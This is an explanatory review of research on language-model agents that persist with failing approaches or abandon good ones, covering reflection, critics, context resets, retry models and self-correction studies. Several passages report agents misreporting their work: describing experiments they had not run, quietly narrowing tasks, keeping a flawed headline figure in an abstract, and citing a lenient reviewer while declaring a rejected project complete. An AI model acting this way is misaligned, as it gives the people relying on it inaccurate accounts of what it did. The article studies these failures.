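# Reflection, critics, context resets and other remedies for language-model agents stuck on failing approaches

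## What a stuck agent does

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each turn, the model reads a body of text and writes an action, such as a command to run or a file to change. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or its budget ends. Companies and researchers now run such agents for hours or days at a time, mostly on software and machine learning. In long runs, agents often keep working at an approach that has already failed, even though they have time and money left to try another. Researchers have proposed many remedies since about 2023. Some make the model write down why it failed. Others add a second model to comment on the agent's work, clear out the text the agent reads, start the task over, or train the model to change course. How much a remedy can help depends on what goes wrong in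 the run.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a botanical garden wants a program that names a plant from a photograph of its leaf. It gives an agent 60,000 labelled photographs, one graphics processor (GPU) and 24 hours. The agent writes and runs a script that trains an image classifier, which names the right species for 78% of a set of photographs it was not trained on. This percentage is the validation score, and the agent spends the rest of the day trying to raise it. The garden will judge the work by the classifier's score on a hidden test set of other photographs.

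The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around the model. It runs the model's commands, controls what the model sees of the results, and may start, stop or restart the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

The context is the text that the model reads before each action. It holds the garden's instructions, the model's earlier actions and the results of those actions. Its maximum size, the context window, is about a million tokens in the leading models of 2026 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A day of training logs can exceed that, and the harness must then drop or summarise something. The workspace consists of the files and running programs the agent has produced, here the training scripts, the saved classifiers and whatever is still running on the GPU. It remains intact if the harness clears the context. The trajectory is the full sequence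 of actions and results in one run.

External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from somewhere other than the model's own judgement, such as an error message or a validation score. An agent that rereads its training script and concludes that the code looks correct has received none. The leaf classifier is an easy case because every training run produces a new score. An agent writing a research paper gets far less external feedback, and what it gets is harder to interpret.

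### Three forms of fixation, and the opposite error

Fixation means continuing to repeat or refine an approach when the available evidence favours trying another. The evidence matters because persistence is often right. For example, an agent should continue with an approach if every change adds half a point to the validation score.

The simplest form of stuck behavior is repeating an action that has just failed. For example, a training script crashes because the GPU has too little memory, and the agent reruns the same command and gets the same error, perhaps a dozen times. The error message is clear, and a simple program could detect the repetition.

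Refining one idea while better ones go untried is harder to see, because nothing fails. An agent might tune the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the classifier) through thirty runs, raising the score from 84.1% to 84.6%, without ever trying a network already trained on millions of other images. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 autonomous research runs and describes a real case. One agent had to recover hidden physical parameters from simulated data in six problems, and was graded on its mean improvement over a published reference. By its fourth submission it beat the reference on four problems, but it scored −12.1 on a problem about fluid seeping through porous material, which pulled the mean down to −2.03. The agent noted in its log that this problem dominated the mean. After one more attempt on it, the agent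 concluded that the data prevented further improvement, and went on to raise a problem where it already beat the reference from +0.38 to +0.79. This moved the mean to −1.96. Halving the deficit on the seepage problem would have moved it about fifteen times as far. If that limit was real, the switch made sense, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for it.

The remaining form, patching a failed research plan with caveats, occurs when the agent is producing a document that makes claims. After the central experiment fails, the agent keeps its design, narrows the claim and adds limitations until each sentence is defensible but the original question is still unanswered. Fei and colleagues describe a run on forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems, in which the agent's headline result was that a simple, interpretable model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had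 barely trained and did little better than always predicting the average. In the self-review at the end of its report, the agent called this comparison "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a naive forecast for comparison would have taken almost no extra work, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

The opposite error is premature abandonment, which means dropping an approach on evidence too weak to reject it. In the garden example, the agent tries the pretrained network for ten minutes, sees 76%, and never returns to it. In another run from the same collection, the task was image restoration, and the agent loaded a strong pretrained network called SwinIR, which took 73 seconds for one pass and then hung. One log entry gives the cause as an incompatibility between the network and the hardware. The agent dropped the strong pretrained networks and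 finished with weaker ones of its own, scoring slightly below the best published result. Another part of the log shows that the actual cause was a GPU jammed by processes the agent had killed, and that the GPU had since come free.

A remedy for one of these errors can worsen the other. Suppose a harness forces a new approach after three training runs without improvement. This helps an agent that would otherwise keep tuning the learning rate, but it also stops an agent whose good idea needed a fourth run. The same agent can make both errors while working on a single task.

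### The CRUX study

The closest look at such runs comes from CRUX, a group of researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. Because neither paper was public, the agent could not have memorised the answers or found them online. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and adjusted by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data (the TabPFN family) has become less accurate on new, unlabelled data.

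Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, a separate allowance of GPU time, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents could check their spending and the clock at any time, and could start subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own context. One subagent served as a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

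The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical barrier they failed to clear was a bug in the harness. They did not end up in a loop of unresolvable errors, although nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed before the runs had expected this. The crudest form of fixation therefore played no real part in what followed.

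The original researchers nevertheless rejected both results, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, which have little power to detect a real effect, and discarded them when the tests came out negative. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. By the fourteenth hour, the TabPFN agent had rejected all six approaches it considered, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued in its paper that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the original researcher who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

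Instructions to explore for longer had little effect. After pilot runs in which agents committed too early, the researchers barred the agents from starting to write for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results, and never tested the other two. Both agents also tended to start with their most ambitious idea and work downwards, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker idea, and they held on to the poor one that remained.

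The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision (the count in the study's results; the introduction puts it in the dozens). The agents held on by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The AI reviews had raised many of the points that the human reviewers later raised, including the hand-picked data, but they listed the fatal objections alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The outside tools also disagreed with each other. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

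It is unclear how good the AI reviews were. They mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright, and Kirgis and colleagues think that harsher and better calibrated verdicts might have led the agents to change direction. However, both papers were bad, so the study cannot distinguish a reviewer that recognises quality from one that rejects everything.

Neither agent was short of money or time. The personality agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both could have had a subagent start again from the research question without the failed attempts in its context, but they rarely did this, although they routinely used subagents for other work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study's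 design may be partly to blame for the negative-results paper, because the agent had to hand in a paper and had no option to report that it had found nothing.

To check whether the harness was at fault, the researchers repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, using a harness that restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped with budget left. Where the Opus agents had underspent, this agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It went through one hypothesis after another and started a large-scale test of a candidate only when most of the money was gone. The agent's paper still made no new contribution, rested on experiments too small for its claims, and received rejections from its AI reviewer. It did use a real dataset whose distribution had shifted, while the Opus runs had relied almost entirely on artificial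 shifts. Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as a reproduction of the same failures. That is fair for the agent's judgement about evidence, but its spending pattern was different, and a reminder to spend more, which might have helped the Opus agents, would have been useless here.

The study has only five runs: two pilots with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the two main runs and the repeat. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions by their own methods, which might have biased them against a different approach. Several members of the core team disclose that they have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The harness bug forced 14 context resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, but the researchers doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were equally poor. They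 also disagree about the cause, with some seeing a lack of creativity and others a kind of lock-in. The observations about what the agents did are better supported than any of these explanations, because they come from logs and spending records.

### How often it happens

Five runs are too few to give a rate, but the 800 that Fei and colleagues collected come closer. Eight combinations of harness and model each attempted 100 tasks once. The tasks were drawn from published research in seven scientific fields, and 70 were open-ended while 30 had a numerical target. A separate agent read each run's logs, code and report and labeled its failures using a list of 45 patterns. Five of those patterns concern fixation and its opposite.

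| Pattern | Share of 800 runs | Lowest and highest system, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw identified in self-review, not fixed | 82.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash 60, Qwen3.7-Max 92 |
| Staying inside a narrow set of hypotheses ("frame-lock") | 23.0% | GLM-5.2 12, GPT-5 mini 35 |
| Persisting along a dead end | 20.2% | Claude Opus 4.8 11, Qwen3.7-Max 28 |
| Stopping at the first difficulty | 16.1% | Claude Sonnet 5 6, GPT-5 mini 44 |
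| Over-tuning minor settings | 12.0% | GPT-5 mini 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash 19 |

The first row is by far the largest. It is the pattern seen in the heating forecast, where the report includes the diagnosis but the conclusion does not change. Such a run already contains a correct diagnosis of its fault, which is a reason to expect less from any remedy that only adds more diagnosis.

GPT-5 mini has the fewest cases of over-tuning and the most cases of early stopping. Its over-tuning count is probably low because runs that end early leave little time for it. A low count for one kind of failure can therefore result from another. Early stopping in the table means that the agent ends the whole task, whereas premature abandonment means that it gives up on one approach too soon. In one extreme case of early stopping, the agent wrote up a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction, and ended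 the run after 65 seconds.

These rates are rough. The judging agent agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that figure covers all 45 patterns together. Fei and colleagues treat patterns that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning as less certain, and all five patterns in the table are of this kind. The rates also depend heavily on the threshold for counting a case. The judge considered frame-lock established in 184 runs and marked another 309 as partial cases. Each run had a four-hour limit, and time pressure may explain some of the early stopping. The list of patterns has no entry for repeating an identical failed action, so the study did not measure how common that is.

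Agents also stopped early when they had no deadline. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, propose 15 follow-up projects to their own papers, and nine leading agents attempted each project with no time limit. In early experiments, agents often ended their sessions with the work incomplete, so the researchers relaunched them up to five times in the same workspace. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and an automated judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often for describing work that the agent had not done. Lee and colleagues list insufficient backtracking and reducing the scope of the task without being asked among the recurring weaknesses in the trajectories. Kirgis and colleagues point to similar behaviour in PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language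 models. Its organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

The easiest way to isolate poor recovery is to break an agent's first plan on purpose. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, wrote 830 database questions, each solvable through at least two separate sets of functions from a library of 4,450. When an agent called a function it needed, the test could disable that function and return an error, leaving another route open. Every model they tested lost accuracy when functions failed, though larger models scored higher overall. The loss grew with the number of irrelevant functions in view. When the researchers closed every route, some models recognised that no solution existed and others used up all their turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of the same period, well behind those of 2026,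 so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. The design is still valuable because the researchers know whether a better approach was available, which is usually in doubt.

### The two standard tests

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from tasks that a program can score, and two collections of these tasks recur. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent trains models and submits predictions, and a grading program scores them with the competition's own measure and compares the result with the human leaderboard. The leaf classifier could be one of these tasks. MLE-bench is useful for studying narrow refinement because an agent can produce a validation score for every attempt and has to decide what to try next. It shows little about patching with caveats because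 the agent has no research paper to defend.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, screened for clarity by human engineers. The agent receives a project's code and a report, and has to write a fix that passes tests it does not see. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws weaken the benchmark, but comparing the same model with and without a remedy is still somewhat useful because both versions face the same faulty tests. However, a model that remembers the fix is unlikely to get stuck, and on the hardest problems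 an apparent failure to recover may be a correct fix that the tests rejected.

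## How a recorded failure can make its own repetition more likely

When an agent's action fails, the harness normally adds the action, exactly as the model wrote it, and the error message to the context. Most harnesses have done this since ReAct, the 2022 method that set the pattern for today's agents. The practice seems well justified because the error comes from a program and is therefore external feedback. Manus, the maker of a general-purpose agent, advises developers to leave failures in the context. According to *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of that advice, a model that sees a failed action and its error moves away from similar actions, and erasing the failure removes the evidence it needs to adapt.

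After an agent's action fails, both the action and its error message are in the model's context. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the action, but language models also tend to copy text in their context, which makes repetition more likely, so the net effect has to be measured.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared how likely a model is to write a particular failing action before and after the harness records the failure. The difference is the corrective gain:

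corrective gain = log P(failed action, before the record) − log P(failed action, after the record)

The gain is positive if the record made the action less likely, as intended, and negative if it made repetition more likely. For example, if the probability rises from 1% to 3%, the gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.03, or about −1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

To separate copying from the effect of the message, Gumaan scored the same action in a context that never occurred in the real environment. The failed call is in the transcript, but the result below it is a neutral acknowledgement ("Call recorded.") that gives no sign of success or failure. Gumaan calls such invented results counterfactual observations. They split the effect in two:

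- copying term = log P(action, neutral record) − log P(action, no record)
- meaning term = log P(action, error record) − log P(action, neutral record)

When the copying and meaning terms are added, the neutral record cancels, and the sum equals the corrective gain with its sign reversed. For the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 nats and the meaning term was 4.00, so the gain was −13.91. For feedback to work as intended, the meaning term would have to be negative and larger in magnitude than the copying term.

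The main test used six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. A program broke each correct tool call in a fixed way, such as changing the argument `name` to `contact_name` in a contact lookup, so all the models faced the same mistakes. A second environment, used with only three of the six models, ran short Python programs with one deliberate bug each and returned the interpreter's real output.

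The gain was negative for every model in both environments, by about one nat per token of the action, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely. In the office environment, the probability of the failed call among four fixed candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The copying term accounted for 83% of the increase. The meaning term was small and its sign varied. The office error messages made repetition slightly more likely, possibly because they name the tool and the argument again, while the Python errors made it slightly less likely. The correct call also became more likely because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was far smaller.

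Rewording the error message, either by cutting it to a category name or by adding a hint that named the right argument, changed the log-probability of repeating the failed call by less than 0.3 nats, which is within the margin of error. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message, as Python often does, raised it by 0.71 nats. The log-probability was 3.33 nats higher after the same call had failed twice than after one failure, and 4.03 nats higher after three.

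These ratios are large partly because the starting probabilities were tiny. The models would rarely have written the broken calls on their own, and most still did not after the failure was recorded. Gumaan also checked whether the model's most probable output was the failed call, word for word. This happened on 19% of items on average, but nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, whose rates were 27% to 43%. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for the other two models.

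### Remedies in the small models

If most of the harm comes from the text of the call, the obvious remedy is to remove the call and keep the diagnosis. Gumaan's harness replaced the call with a short diagnosis, such as that an argument to the calendar tool had the wrong format. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from removing the call's text. Adding a "do not repeat" instruction raised the log-probability of repetition by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

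Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six actions per task. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and therefore gives the same output whenever the context is the same. Another remedy blocks the last token of any call that has already failed as the model writes, so the model can begin the same call but cannot finish it. The last remedy deletes the failed attempt from the context.

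| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, plus a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the standard record, bans the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
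| Uses the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition, and the description probably did, but neither led to more solved tasks. One reason is that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call. Oddly, the instruction raised success by 17 points without a clear effect on repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and the result could easily change because it comes from one model and 24 tasks. Gumaan later writes that the description raised success, but the paper's own results contradict this.

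In one task, the ban reduced the repetition count to zero, but the model still failed. It had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. Without the ban, it got the conversion right, then wrote a save command that the tool rejected and repeated it four more times. With the ban, it kept the same command but started adding fragments of the error message as an extra argument, and the file was never saved.

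The free runs also qualify the headline result. Deleting the record led to more repetition than keeping it (80% versus 31%), so for this model the standard record was better than none. The results differ because the mistakes in the first test were generated by a program and were ones the model was unlikely to make, so their probability could not fall much. In the free runs, the mistakes were the model's own first choices, which it will make again under greedy decoding unless something in the context changes.

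### Yang's model of contaminated retries

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) models whole attempts and gives the opposite advice about deletion. An attempt has T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ if the context still contains a failed attempt. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context and with a lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T in a contaminated one.

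Suppose the agent may try K times. If the harness clears the context before each retry, and if the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p₀)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

clean retries: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

If the failures stay in the context, the first attempt still fails with probability 1 − p₀, but each of the K − 1 later attempts fails with probability 1 − p₁:

contaminated retries: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

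Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − p₀) × [(1 − p₁)^(K−1) − (1 − p₀)^(K−1)]. Because p₁ is smaller than p₀, the bracket is positive whenever K is at least 2, so clean retries do better under these assumptions. Yang's printed proof reverses the inequality between p₀ and p₁, but its conclusion is correct.

Yang applies the model to results that Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, reported on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. With p₀ = 0.761, p₁ = 0.113 and K = 3:

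- clean: 1 − 0.239³ = 1 − 0.014, or about 98.6%
- contaminated: 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 1 − 0.188, or about 81.2%

The cost grows with the target. Reaching 95% would take three clean attempts, against fifteen contaminated ones.

The 98.6% figure is a prediction that assumes retries are independent, not a measurement. Yang calculated the model's one free parameter, p₁, from the 81.2% figure alone, so the model was bound to match that figure and the match isn't evidence for it.

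Another, simpler explanation for the 81.2% is that some problems are too hard for the agent however often it tries. If it had a 0.937 chance per attempt of solving each of 81.2% of the problems and no chance of solving the rest, independent retries in clean contexts would give 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three, exactly as reported. Problems with faulty tests, which OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found in large numbers, could easily be among those it never solves. In Yang's comparison, two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, also fell short of the independence formula, even though they retried from a fresh start. They solved 49.5% and 44.1% of their problems within five attempts, where the formula predicts 86.7% and 79.0%. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty and places them outside the model, but task difficulty could also account for some or all of Verdent's gap.

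Verdent's retries may not have shared a context, though Yang assumes they did. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines the three-attempt figure only as the share of problems solved within three attempts. A later page, Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), compares the measure to a developer who tries something, fails, rolls back and tries again, which sounds closer to a clean retry.

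### Why the two papers disagree about clearing the context

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps, while Gumaan found that deletion led to the most repetition. Yang's model assumes that each clean retry is a new draw with probability p₀ of success. With greedy decoding, however, the same model in an identical context writes the same action, so a retry is not a new draw. If the tools also behave the same way, retrying solves only the problems that the first attempt solved, and the share solved stays at 76.1%. Gumaan notes that random sampling would restore some of the variation.

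Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it by something other than the failed action. A context reset with a written handoff should do this if the handoff describes the failure without quoting it. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) gives some independent support. In it, Zenkri and Brock had a language model try to open a mechanical lockbox by moving its joints. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the model receives the same description again, with nothing new to prompt a different move. The model got into fewer loops when the researchers added noise to its observations, though this is an association and the noise may have helped in other ways.

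### Tests on larger models

Gumaan's token-level result covers only models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and within each model family the effect shrank as the models got larger. Extrapolating in a straight line suggests the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on this extrapolation.

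*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In a side analysis, the corrective gain was positive on average, at +0.45 nats per token in the smaller group of models and +0.52 in the larger group. Recording a failure usually made models of this size less likely to repeat it, as intended, and made repetition more likely on only about 12% of items. The comparison with Gumaan is loose because many of the failed calls in this test were correct calls that hit a temporary fault, so their probability was high to begin with and had more room to fall.

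The larger models often abandoned a failed call too soon. In these tests, the right response to a temporary error, such as a briefly unavailable server, was to repeat the call. Five of the six models in the first experiment did so in at most 37% of cases.

That experiment varied how the same error reached the model. The harness either left the error in the tool's result or removed the failed exchange and restated the error as a note in the user's message. It also added either no guidance or one sentence of it, for example that retrying should succeed. The experiment tested six models on 60 scenarios each, with three kinds of error, and the table averages their results.

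| How the error arrives | Temporary error: repeats the call | Correctable error: fixes the call | Permanent error: stops and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool's result | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| In the tool's result, with guidance | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| As a note | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| As a note, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The note made the models more willing to call the tool again, which helps after temporary and correctable errors and hurts after permanent ones. The guidance sentence states the right action, so the rows with guidance measure whether a model follows an instruction and give little evidence of whether it can diagnose an error.

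A failure specific to Meta's Llama models is not visible in the averages. Llama-3.1-8B almost never stopped after a permanent error. When the harness removed the failed exchange, the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when explicitly ordered not to call any tool again. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the harness left the error unchanged, but in only 2% when the harness removed the failed exchange and added the note. Keeping the exchange and placing the note in a new user message raised this to 100%. For these models, deletion removed the evidence that made them stop, which Manus warns about. With the Llama models excluded, keeping or removing the exchange made almost no difference in the synthetic scenarios.

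Woo and colleagues also replayed 30 failure points from real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct next action in 57.8% of cases when the harness kept the exchange and added the note, against 45.6% when it removed the exchange. Under stricter scoring, the gap shrinks enough that chance could explain it. Both methods worked much better than leaving the error message unchanged.

Better next actions did not always lead to finished tasks. Woo and colleagues built the kept exchange and the note into the software that runs the model, along with rules for guessing the kind of error from its wording. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8%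 of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and a version that was always given the correct kind of fault did 17 to 19 points better. Telling an agent to retry may also make a payment or file write take effect twice, a risk these tests did not measure.

Larger models can still loop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents running GPT-4o-mini and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 repeated the same incorrect action on web tasks, sometimes six times or more, but it does not test whether the recorded action is the cause. For models trained to reason at length, *Contextual Drag* (2026) may be more relevant. It found that a wrong solution in the context pulls later attempts towards errors with a similar structure, even when the context marks the solution as wrong. Cleaning the context only partly helped. Banning the exact text of a failed action would not prevent this, because the model can write something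 new that fails for the same reason.

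## Self-correction without outside information

Intrinsic self-correction means that a model revises its answer without external feedback. An agent depends on it whenever no program can check a decision, for example when it considers whether its research plan is sound. Researchers have studied it since 2023, almost entirely by having a model answer a single question, review its answer and answer again. These experiments show fairly precisely when reviewing an answer helps, but they don't involve long runs, tools or a workspace.

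### The generate, criticise, revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its best-known form. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step:

1. Generate: the model reads the task and writes a first output.
2. Criticise: the model reads the task and its output and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that names a particular fault and a concrete way to fix it.
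3. Revise: the model reads the task, all earlier outputs and all the feedback, and writes a new output.

The second and third steps repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches its limit of four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one. It then criticizes the program as slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and revises the program to use it. Madaan and colleagues kept the old outputs in the context so that the model would avoid repeating its mistakes. Gumaan's later measurements of recorded failures cast doubt on whether this works, at least for very small models.

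The loop improved results by about 20 points on average over seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a code optimisation test, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of the programs with the loop and 27.3% without it. The largest gain was in writing dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These scores show how often each version was preferred over the other, so a loop that changed nothing would have scored 50%, and the 49-point difference overstates the improvement.

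Self-correction barely improved maths scores. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The models could repair some of their errors but could not find them on their own. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good, but the gain exceeded 5% when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

### Accuracy before and after review

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the loop on reasoning questions. They had the model answer a question, told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then told it to improve the answer based on the problems it had found. They ran up to two rounds of review. Their main datasets were GSM8K, with 1,319 school-level maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 answered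 all of them, and the other models answered a random 200 from each set.

Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same datasets, but the researchers had checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop once it matched. Huang and colleagues ran the experiments with and without this check.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | Loop stops at the correct answer |
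|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not run |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not run |

Stopping at the correct answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. Random guessing under this rule could account for most of the gain on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. If a program replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the options not yet rejected, it would on average fix a quarter of the original wrong answers in the first round and another quarter in the second. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its reasoning.

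Without that protection, the models often abandoned correct answers. GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. On GSM8K it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

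Two other comparisons in the same paper cast doubt on earlier reported gains. One accounts for the number of model calls, since the calls used for a review could instead produce several independent answers. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote over independent answers with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revise each other's answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. They did not compare the vote with the review loop in the same experiment, but a vote over three answers scored 82.5% with a slightly different version of GPT-3.5, while the loop scored 74.7% after five calls.

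In the other comparison, Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly state that all the words had to appear, although the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 61.1% for the original prompt followed by the full feedback loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

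### Why changing an answer requires judgement

Suppose a model gets a share a of questions right at first. A review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. Then

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × f − a × b

If a is the model's accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and b the share of right answers it spoils, the review helps only if (1 − a) × f is larger than a × b. At 80% accuracy, b must be less than a quarter of f. At 95%, it must be less than one nineteenth of f. A more accurate model needs better judgement for a review to help, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

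In the table below, the model first gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it changes a wrong answer, the new answer is assumed to be right 40% of the time.

| Which answers the model changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all answers, at random | 20 | 2 | 62 |
| The same, but the loop stops at correct answers | 0 | 2 | 82 |
| Half of the wrong answers, 5% of the right ones | 4 | 4 | 80 |
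| Half of the wrong answers, one of the right ones | 1 | 4 | 83 |

Stopping when the answer is correct turns a loss of 18 into a gain of 2, even though the model's judgement is no better. A model that changes wrong answers ten times as often as right ones has some ability to tell them apart but still only breaks even.

Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones is also not enough for self-correction. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of word and picture puzzles, points out that a model that has noticed a conflict may fail to think of a better answer, or may think of one and not adopt it. Both failures lower f in the formula.

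### Sources of feedback and fair comparisons

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature up to May 2024 and classifies self-correction methods by where the feedback comes from.

| Source of feedback | Examples | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own review | Self-Refine | No reliable evidence of gains on general tasks |
| Tools | Code interpreters, proof assistants | Works where the tool is reliable |
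| Outside knowledge | Web search, Wikipedia | Works where the knowledge is reliable |
| Extra training on feedback or corrections | Models trained on critiques by humans or stronger models | Works with large training sets, often over 100,000 examples |
| The correct answer | Stopping the loop when the answer is right | Unavailable in real use |

Their explanation, which the maths results of Self-Refine also suggested, is that models revise well when the feedback is reliable but have difficulty producing such feedback. The exceptions are tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic.

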